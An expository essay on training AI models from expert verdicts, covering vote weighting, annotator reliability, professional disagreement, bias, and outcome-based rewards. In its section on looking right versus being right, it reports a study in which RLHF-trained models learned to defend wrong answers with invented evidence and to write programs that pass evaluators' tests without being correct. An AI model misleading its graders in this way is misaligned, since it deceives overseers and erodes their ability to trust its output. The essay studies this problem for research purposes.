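That logarithm is also the right weight for an expert's vote. Suppose several experts have judged the same case, their errors are independent, and nothing else favours either answer. By Bayes' theorem, each verdict multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the expert's accuracy. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

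weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A specialist who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Three generalists who are each right 65% of the time have a combined weight of 1.86. If the specialist says A and all three generalists say B, a majority vote picks B, but A is more likely to be correct, with a probability of 58%. If a fourth generalist also said B, B would be more likely to be correct.

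Following the specialist in every case gives 90% accuracy. A majority vote among the four, with a coin toss for ties, gives 80%. It would take 17 such generalists to match her by majority vote, so she is cheaper unless she charges more than 17 times as much as one of them.

The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Generalists who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its mistake, and in the extreme case their three votes amount to one vote with a weight of 0.62. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining answers from several language models, calls independence a standard assumption in this research and also adopts it. The assumption is risky when graders secretly consult the same AI model.

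The other assumption is that the developer knows each expert's accuracy. If a specialist gets nine out of ten test cases right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to over 99%, so her weight could be anywhere between 0.2 and 6. Her score on one kind of case is also weak evidence of her accuracy on another.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In much professional work, nobody has the right answers to test experts against. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way around this in 1979, which Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use as a benchmark for their own method. It needs several experts to judge each case, and in outline works like this:

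1. Take the majority's answer as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Compare each expert's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate how often she makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to experts who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake, since a doctor who sees cancer everywhere differs from one who misses it.

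It may seem like a trick to get accuracy out of nothing but votes. In a simple case, though, anyone can check the arithmetic. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each expert is equally accurate whichever is correct. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1) × (2*p*₂ − 1)

The specialist and a generalist agree 62% of the time, and two generalists agree 54.5% of the time, so the left side of the equation is 0.24 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. These figures are enough to calculate the specialist's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Her term, 2*p* − 1, is the square root of 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.09, or 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%.

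But a square root can also be negative. A specialist who is right 10% of the time and generalists who are right 35% of the time would agree exactly as often as a specialist who is right 90% of the time and generalists who are right 65% of the time. Choosing between the two requires assuming that the group is more often right than wrong. The calculation can also overestimate accuracy when graders share errors. Three graders who all copy one source agree every time, so the calculation gives them an accuracy of 100%, even if the source is often wrong.

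### Estimating reliability during training

Dawid and Skene's method determines the final labels before training starts. Several projects from 2026 instead estimate each annotator's reliability during training, using what the model has learned so far about the task.

Ghiasvand and colleagues treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and training finds the mixture that best explains each annotator's labels. This works even when only one person has labelled each example, as is common when experts are expensive. On three collections of real labels from crowdworkers whose quality varied widely, the method beat the best of its rivals, which included majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method, by 2.9 points on average. The researchers had selected the best and worst workers for these collections, which favours a method that tells them apart. A version for several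 tasks estimates how reliable each annotator is on each task, which comes close to what Daniels-Koch and Freedman had asked for.

For comparisons, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates each worker's *c* together with the rewards. *c* ranges from 1 for an ideal worker to −1 for someone who reliably picks the worse item, with 0 for someone who clicks at random. Only the product of *c* and the reward gap affects the choices, so doubling every reward and halving every *c* would fit the data equally well. The software therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and its estimates show who is more reliable than whom but not how reliable anyone is in absolute terms.

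*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also allows a negative *c*, so that training reverses a hostile expert's verdicts and learns from them. This is riskier because the fit would be just as good if every reward and every *c* changed sign, and the policy would then learn to do the opposite of what it should. The method picked the right direction in about 99% of simulated settings where reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones. But if a lone specialist knows better than a majority with a shared misconception, such a method could label her hostile and reverse her verdicts. A few cases with known outcomes would guard against this. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work by Czempin and others that uses a small trusted set of comparisons to choose between versions of a reward model.

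These results come from crowdworkers and simulations, so they don't show that the methods can find the best surgeon or investor. Suitable data are also rare. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which shrinks training updates when annotators seem unreliable, found very few public datasets with several annotations per example. A firm that collects its own verdicts can at least record who gave each one and have more than one expert judge some cases. This costs little, and the information is impossible to reconstruct later.

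### Whose judgement is missing

Weighting experts' judgments cannot recover the views of experts who were never asked. HealthBench's 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries, an average of about four per country if each is counted once, which is far fewer than the number of medical specialties. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used a language model to sort the questions into 26 specialties, and more than half of the questions fell into family, internal and emergency medicine. Among the cases that physicians graded to check the scoring, 6,011 were in family medicine and only 44 in vascular surgery.

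Countries differ in their emergency numbers, their available drugs and what a family doctor handles alone. Telling a patient to call 911 is excellent advice in Ohio but useless in Shanghai. *ClinConsensus* (2026) is a separate collection for Chinese medical models, with 2,500 cases and 30 physician-reviewed criteria for each. The general market for expert feedback leans heavily towards the United States, where four fifths of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025 were located.

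Schools of practice are harder to count because developers may never record them. A panel's organisers will know each therapist's degree and country, but perhaps not whether she practises cognitive behavioural therapy, which addresses present habits of thought, or psychodynamic therapy, which explores the past. They could recruit therapists from ten countries without noticing that all of them belong to the same school.

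Estimates of skill can worsen a gap in the pool of experts. If nine of ten doctors trained in one country, the tenth will often disagree with them, and Dawid and Skene's method will count her local knowledge as error. A system that chooses whom to ask may then stop asking her. Freedman and colleagues warn of this and suggest that developers check reliability estimates for bias and set fairness limits on the distribution of questions among experts.

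### How often professionals agree

Even on a well-chosen panel, competent professionals agree much less than an outsider might expect.

| What they judged | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether a reply to someone in distress was desirable (OpenAI) | 71–77% |
| Which piece of professional work was better (GDPval) | 71% |
| Whether an answer met a criterion (HealthBench) | 77.5% of cases without a split |
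| Breast biopsies | 75%, but 48% for borderline cases |
| Whether a piece of work met a pass/fail criterion (MKA) | 99.8% |

The first row concerns the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI calls their agreement fair. For *GDPval* (2025), people compared work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced it. They agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and haste can't explain this because they spent more than an hour on each comparison and wrote detailed reasons. An automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

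The 99.8% comes from *MKA* (2026), which tests AI systems on complete professional tasks. Its raters checked one criterion at a time instead of comparing whole pieces of work. Breaking a judgement into parts seems to help, but it isn't enough on its own, because HealthBench's physicians also judged single criteria and disagreed far more often. A narrow factual criterion requires less judgement than one about whether an answer asks for enough context.

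The HealthBench figure is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the agreement could arise by chance. Physicians said that the criterion was met in 77% of judgements, and two people who said yes at random that often would agree about 65% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians score below 0.4. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, so the figure depends heavily on how one counts agreement.

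Experts agree least when judging how promising an idea is. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts sorted research pitches into four levels of quality, and their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance. Their majority verdict matched the study's own labels 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The pooled verdicts therefore carried some signal even though the experts barely agreed, but the 41.6% excludes pitches on which the vote was tied.

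### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of HealthBench's physicians to find out where the disagreement comes from. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

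This suggests that a few very harsh or lenient graders aren't skewing HealthBench. It doesn't show that the physicians were equally skilled, because a careless grader can say yes as often as a careful one. Physicians also seemed to agree no better within their own specialty, but their specialties had to be guessed from the cases they had graded, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect.

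Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where other physicians had marked the question as missing important information or ambiguously worded. They split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty marked was that medicine itself has no clear answer, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with neither kind of uncertainty. Perhaps physicians who know that medicine has no answer can agree that a reply should admit it, but make different assumptions when details about the patient are missing.

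Developers can therefore prevent some disagreement by writing better cases before deciding how to handle the rest. But the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

Some of the remainder probably comes from experts disagreeing with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time, slightly more than the 48% agreement in the table. Lin's patent experts repeated few of their own scores after three months. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 81.8% comes from physicians' inconsistency and how much from their settled opinions.

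Two checks can help to separate these. Developers can show some experts the same case again after a few weeks. An expert who holds a minority view will repeat it, while one who was wavering may not. Developers can also check whether the same experts dissent each time. Suppose ten experts split 60/40 on each of 20 pairs that differ in the same way. If they belong to two schools, the same four dissent each time, and two members of one school always agree. If all ten waver, the dissenters change from pair to pair, and any two experts agree about 47% of the time. Pooling the votes hides this difference, which is another reason to record who gave each verdict.

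### What pooling does to a divided profession

When a profession divides 60/40 in favor of A, the reward gap is 0.41, as in the radiologists' example. The gap is the same if every member chooses A 60% of the time. A reward model trained only on pooled comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, however many comparisons it gets.

Training can then exaggerate the split. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either option, training with a drift penalty of β = 1 reproduces the original 1.5-to-1 odds in favor of A. With β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy writes A 98% of the time.

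This is an improvement for the united group. All ten experts think A is slightly better but often make mistakes, so the policy is right more often than they are, much as Goldberg's formulas were more consistent than his psychologists. For the divided group, the view of four competent experts out of ten has almost disappeared, so the model's answers will seem certain to users even though its own experts disagree.

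Pooling can also misrepresent what the experts prefer. Suppose ten experts all prefer A to B, but six rank both above C and four rank both below it. No set of rewards fits these votes. Since A always beats B, A should beat C more often than B does, but each beats C by six votes to four. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and others that a single reward model of this kind can't represent a mixture of different ones.

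Votes also don't show how strongly each expert prefers a reply. Six of ten therapists may choose reply A because they find it slightly warmer, while the other four think it could harm the patient. Reply A still wins the vote, and the policy learns to write replies like it.

### Ways to keep a disagreement visible

One way to handle disagreement among experts is to use a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a version of this distributional approach in 2023. Suppose six experts would give answer A a score of 2 and four would give it −2, while all ten would give answer B 0.3. A has the higher average, at 0.4, but its scores are widely spread, so a developer who wants to avoid strong objections can choose B. A wide spread doesn't show whether experts hold different views or score inconsistently.

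Training a separate model for each school preserves more of the experts' differences. Ghiasvand and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model that predicted each annotator's label separately did better than one trained on majority votes. They also point to "jury learning", in which the developer decides whose predicted verdicts count when the model is in use. A hospital, for example, could choose a jury of its own specialists. The main drawback of separate models is that each has less data to train on. If a team has 3,000 comparisons and its experts split 60/40 between two schools, it has 1,800 for one and 1,200 for the other. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, although a narrow task may need fewer. Schools that agree on most things can share one model with a small adjustment for each, which wastes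 less data.

Asking the user makes sense when the right answer depends on something she knows. A lawyer can say which country's law applies, and a therapist can say which method she uses. Asking may even remove the disagreement if the experts split because they assumed different facts. But experts don't always agree on when to ask. Of HealthBench's seven themes, experts split most often on the one about seeking context, at 30%. Users also can't settle every dispute. A patient who learns that cardiologists disagree about a drug can't judge which of them is right.

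In adjudication, someone senior decides the contested cases. *OSReward* (2026) used it to label whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Three graduate students judged each record independently and had to write down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The whole effort took about 800 hours. Adjudication works well when someone has missed a detail, because a reviewer can check the record again.

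Adjudication works less well for tacit knowledge and for real differences of opinion. A reviewer who reads written reasons tends to favour the expert who explains herself best, and an expert with a sound hunch may be unable to explain it. If two schools disagree, the final label reflects only the view of the reviewer's school. Adjudicators could mark such cases as contested instead of choosing one side, and leave them to one of the other methods.

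### Where safety requires one standard

In some replies, a developer shouldn't preserve the experts' disagreement. Someone who writes to a chatbot about suicide can't reasonably be expected to choose between schools of psychiatry first, and their standard of care shouldn't depend on which answer the model samples. People can also inspect and test a single standard. OpenAI, for example, used its written guides to score its new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By its automatic tests, 91% of the replies complied, compared with 77% for the previous version. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a model meant to satisfy several incompatible standards. However, compliance only means that the model follows the guides, and the clinicians who rated its replies still disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time.

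A majority vote is a poor way to set a safety standard. If six in ten clinicians prefer a warm reply without a crisis line and four insist on including one, pooling their preferences removes it. A written rule can require the crisis line because it adds only a sentence and leaving it out could lead to a death. The minority may be right about the danger, so whoever writes the rule should ask for their reasons before counting votes.

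The common standard can be narrow. Clinicians of every school can probably accept that a reply to someone in immediate danger must point to urgent help, even if they disagree about how to talk about the person's childhood. Developers can enforce the rule about urgent help for everyone and use separate models or the user's choice for how to discuss childhood. But a mistake in the common standard reaches every user, and comparing models won't reveal it because they all follow the same standard.

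## When expert approval is the wrong target

Weighting experts' votes helps only if somebody on the panel is right. Sometimes a whole profession is wrong about a question, or a model's answer is too hard for its graders to check. The experts may then all approve a wrong answer, and training teaches the model their mistake.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied people whose intuitions were remarkably good, so they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

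"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" treats intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory and the pattern supplies the answer. This produces skilled judgement only if the environment contains valid cues, which are signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Valid cues don't have to make the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill still improves her bets.

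Neither condition depends on how sure the expert feels. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained convinced. This is a problem for training a model on tacit knowledge, because an expert who "just knows" that a draft is bad may be using cues she learned over many years or may have no skill at the task, and she can't tell which by introspection.

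### From firefighters to forecasters

Fire commanders seem to meet both conditions. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and commanders learn the signs over a decade or more of real and imagined fires. Klein and two colleagues found in the 1980s that commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if it seemed likely to fail. But researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, so this work is better evidence of how respected commanders decide than of how often they are right.

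The evidence on nurses in neonatal intensive care is stronger, because lab tests could confirm their hunches. Some nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the baby's blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers using cognitive task analysis then identified a set of cues, including some that weren't in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

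Anaesthetists should also be able to develop good intuition, since a patient's blood pressure and breathing respond to a drug within minutes. This argument is based on the nature of the job, not on measurements of their accuracy. It also doesn't cover everything they do, because if a patient becomes confused two days after the operation, someone else may notice instead.

Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was going to rise, its price would already have risen. Kahneman and Klein add that a financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well and still have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. They call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. So even if Bridgewater's investors are excellent judges of which articles matter to a colleague, that doesn't necessarily mean a model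 should learn from them which shares to buy.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts did no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts, because history depends on too many accidents for anyone to predict it far ahead.

Research on clinical judgement gives the most systematic comparison of experts with formulas. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. A review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. The formulas were often wrong too, but they did better mainly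 because they used weak cues consistently, which people find hard.

Kahneman and Klein also cite an earlier survey of professions by James Shanteau, which found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants but poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud. A developer therefore needs to examine the particular task, not just the expert's job title, before collecting verdicts.

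### Noise and shared bias

Noise is error that varies at random from one judgement to the next, for example because a grader is tired. Shared bias is error that a whole group of experts makes in the same direction. If *n* experts rate the same output independently, the error in their average rating is

expected squared error = bias² + noise²/*n*

Suppose investors overrate confidently written memos by 10 points out of 100, and each rating also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. A single rating has an expected squared error of 200, of which 100 comes from the bias and 100 from the random error. Averaging 100 ratings reduces the random part to 1 but leaves the bias part at 100, for a total of 101.

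When experts compare memos, a larger panel can do worse than a single expert. Suppose a cautious memo deserves 65 points and a confident one deserves 60. The bias raises the confident memo's score to 70 on average, so a single investor picks the wrong memo 64% of the time. A majority of nine investors picks it 81% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99%. Without the bias, these would be the chances of picking the right memo.

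A reward model fitted to many verdicts behaves like the large panel. It averages out inconsistencies in the investors' judgement, much as Goldberg's formulas did for his psychologists, but keeps the errors they share. Agreement among the investors can't reveal those errors, just as agreement among assessors who all favour neat handwriting can't reveal their bias.

Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts who had ample opportunity to learn their trade but still gave too much weight to a player's appearance. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to rate players higher for looking athletic, and adding verdicts from more scouts would strengthen that bias.

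Experience can also create bias. One early 20th-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. He had plenty of practice and prompt feedback, but he learned the wrong lesson from both. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments "wicked."

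Training on experts' verdicts can still be useful where cues are weak, because the model will at least be consistent. But the model can't learn a cue that none of the experts respond to. Formulas fitted to outcomes can find such cues, which is one of their advantages over human judges.

### Looking right and being right

Even an unbiased expert has to judge an answer by how it looks to her. *Phantom Evidence*, a 2026 essay on generative AI in science, argues that people can infer truth from a convincing appearance only as long as the two usually go together. It argues that generative AI breaks this link because it can produce convincing text with almost no effort, whether or not the text is true. Training on approval may weaken the link further, because it rewards answers for looking convincing.

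In 2024 Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For question answering, they used two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one to general votes on chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest of its tests, because human evaluators had turned out to rely on a few easy tests of their own.

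People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

| | Answers, specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
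| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Without anyone intending it, training led the model to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some of these programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

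The models had seven billion parameters and are now several generations old. The evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words. A professional who spends an hour on work in her own field should be harder to fool.

### Whether specialists are misled

Recent trials suggest that specialists are also vulnerable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with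 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Seniority only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the later ones.

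Those doctors were making their own diagnoses, but the experts in *EduPanel* (2026) did something closer to grading. They checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, catching 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct assessments. They seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so some evidently noticed a problem but left their rating unchanged. A developer who collected only the ratings would lose that information.

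These errors were all planted or simulated. None of the three studies trained a model on specialists' approval and then tested whether other specialists found its mistakes harder to spot, as Wen's team did with less specialised evaluators. But the studies do show that specialists have weaknesses that such training could reward a model for exploiting.

### Help for the evaluator

A model's explanation gives only the case for its answer, so the most obvious way to help people judge that answer can also mislead them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of answers people accepted as correct that were wrong. When people read an explanation in favour of the model's answer, they accepted more answers and their false trust was very high. False trust was lowest when they read the case for and against. A review of medical education, *Cognitive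 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations don't reliably reduce deference to AI and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) provides similar evidence from law. Participants had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. The study compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" assistance, a term that usually means setting out evidence on the options without arguing for one. When the AI was wrong, evaluative assistance raised the odds of choosing correctly about elevenfold, with a wide margin of error (about 4 to 28 times).

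Gains of this kind do not always improve the overall result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a model that was right 75% of the time and that they knew was usually right. People who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but had no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

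The participants weren't specialists. That matters because when Recchia and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments with more encouraging results, they concluded that people had done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. A specialist with tacit knowledge may have the same advantage, but it shrinks as models learn more.

Physicians benefited from a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors and deliberate errors in half the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from other families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the control group's (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Other models may catch a planted error more easily than a mistake they all make. If models from different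 companies have learned from similar graders, they could share a mistake and give a wrong recommendation a green light.

### Models that know more than their graders

In some fields, models do better than the individuals who might grade them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) found that models significantly outperformed individual physicians on complex cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. No doctor can master every specialty, so the study raises the question of whether it would be fairer to compare models with a whole hospital team. A team of specialists might also be the right grader for these models.

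Graders don't have to be as good as the model, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found. In Kahneman and Klein's example, few people quickly find the one word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, but everyone accepts "sky" when they see it. Likewise, chess grandmasters who had missed a move by Fischer or Kasparov could see that it was right once somebody led them through it. Training a model on graders' approval can therefore make it better than they are, as long as they can follow the reasons for a good answer.

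Experts don't always make use of a model that outperforms them. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), the model working alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who used conventional resources, but giving physicians access to it didn't significantly improve their scores. The physicians may have distrusted its good answers or asked it the wrong questions.

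Grading also becomes less informative as a model improves. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, if half of a model's outputs are wrong, about 81% of the experts' objections are justified. If only a tenth are wrong, that share falls to 33%, because there are fewer errors to find, even though the experts are just as careful. The other two-thirds of their objections would penalise sound work.

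In physics, experts' standards have penalised correct answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine questions on which leading tests had marked an OpenAI model wrong. These included 98 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which was written by experts, on which the model had been marked wrong in every attempt. The model was at fault in eight. The grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the question or the official answer was defective in the other 86. After the researchers excluded faulty questions and corrected the grading, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

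Ansari and colleagues warn that training on such tests may penalise correct reasoning. Suppose a model answers a question correctly seven times out of eight and once makes the same mistake as the answer key. The seven correct answers get a reward of 0 and the mistaken one gets 1. GRPO then gives the mistake an advantage of 2.65 and each correct answer −0.38, so the model learns the mistake.

Many of the 86 questions were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption, so not all of them show a model beating an expert. In the audit, physicists working in their own subfields could tell a sound answer from a bad one when they had time to derive it themselves. They can also revise their judgement, which grading against a fixed answer key doesn't allow.

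In fields without derivations, it is harder to tell whether experts mark down unfamiliar answers. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on 413 decisions that European executives might face. Human experts solved over 90% of them, and the best models solved barely half. The evaluators spent more than 4,000 hours on the work, so haste is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The models may well be worse at such decisions, but experts' standards also defined what counted as a solution, so a good decision that no executive would think of could have scored badly. Only the results of carrying out the decisions would show which explanation is right.

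Experts' own preferences and reactions settle some questions about a model's work, so their approval doesn't need to track a hidden truth. If a senior partner wants letters to clients kept short, her preference defines the right length. Similarly, a physician can tell whether she found the main point of a note quickly. Graders can keep teaching these things to a model even when it knows more than they do.

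### Training on what happens

The main reply to all of this is to reward a model for results and leave approval out of it. Forecasting is the cleanest case, because time eventually supplies the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

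Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A forecast of 100% has a worse expected score, 0.30, but a human reader might well have preferred it because it sounds more confident.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way without expert labels, giving it only information from before each event. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell by half. It also beat a Qwen model seven times its size. Tetlock's findings concern long-term forecasts, whereas this training needs events that resolve soon enough to learn from, so the two don't conflict.

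Outcomes have other weaknesses as a training signal. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, describes them as sparse and highly variable, with little indication of which step in a chain of reasoning deserves credit. In some set-ups, a model may learn only to predict the usual frequency of such events. It may also have read about an event during pretraining, so the survey recommends testing on questions whose answers were not yet known during training.

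In medicine, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Suppose a treatment cuts deaths from 20% to 18%. A trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and might take years. An expert could judge the treatment plan in minutes.

Hospital records also mix the effect of a treatment with the reasons for giving it. A drug might lower the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Suppose doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. On average, 37 of the 100 treated patients die and 23 of the 100 untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful although it lowers the risk in both groups. Unless the records show how ill each patient was, a model rewarded when patients survive would learn to withhold it.

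*medR* (2026), which designs rewards for intensive care, similarly objects to using mortality as the reward. A robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so a model can develop what it calls "superstitious learning". *medR* adds that maximising survival alone may work against a patient's wellbeing. Death rates don't show how to weigh an extra month of life against a month of nausea. Patients have to decide that, with help from clinicians who have seen what each choice is like.

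Automatic tests avoid the delay, but only thorough ones measure success. The programs in Wen's study had to pass two easy tests, and the model learned to pass them without solving the problem. A weak test is a proxy reward and, like any other proxy, becomes less reliable when a model is over-optimised against it.

### Combining outcomes with expert judgement

Outcomes can be used to check a reward even when they don't supply it. *medR* rewards the model during training for stabilising the patient's condition, which clinicians can observe at the time, and then uses mortality to evaluate whether a candidate reward produces good treatment policies. The same approach could work for expert verdicts. A bank might train a model on loan officers' assessments, then look at which loans defaulted before deciding whose assessments to use in the next round. This would require far fewer outcomes than training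 on defaults directly, because the bank would only be choosing among a few sets of assessments.

*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) combines both kinds of signal in one reward for a model that recommends treatment for liver cancer. Part of the reward checks whether the model correctly identifies nine features of the case, such as the size and number of tumours and the stage of the disease. Another part depends on patients' outcomes. The checks address the problem of credit, since a model that misreads the stage loses reward even if the patient does well.

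Expert comparisons can also help when experts' own decisions are flawed. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that methods which infer a goal from clinicians' behaviour usually assume that the behaviour is close to optimal, although skill, hospital rules and patients all vary. Comparing two courses of treatment doesn't require that assumption, because one can be better than the other even if both contain mistakes. But if clinicians share a misconception about sepsis, their comparisons will be wrong in the same direction. Patient outcomes could reveal the error if the hospital has recorded enough about its patients to rule out other explanations, and if the treatment hasn't helped to cause the outcome that seems to confirm the misconception.
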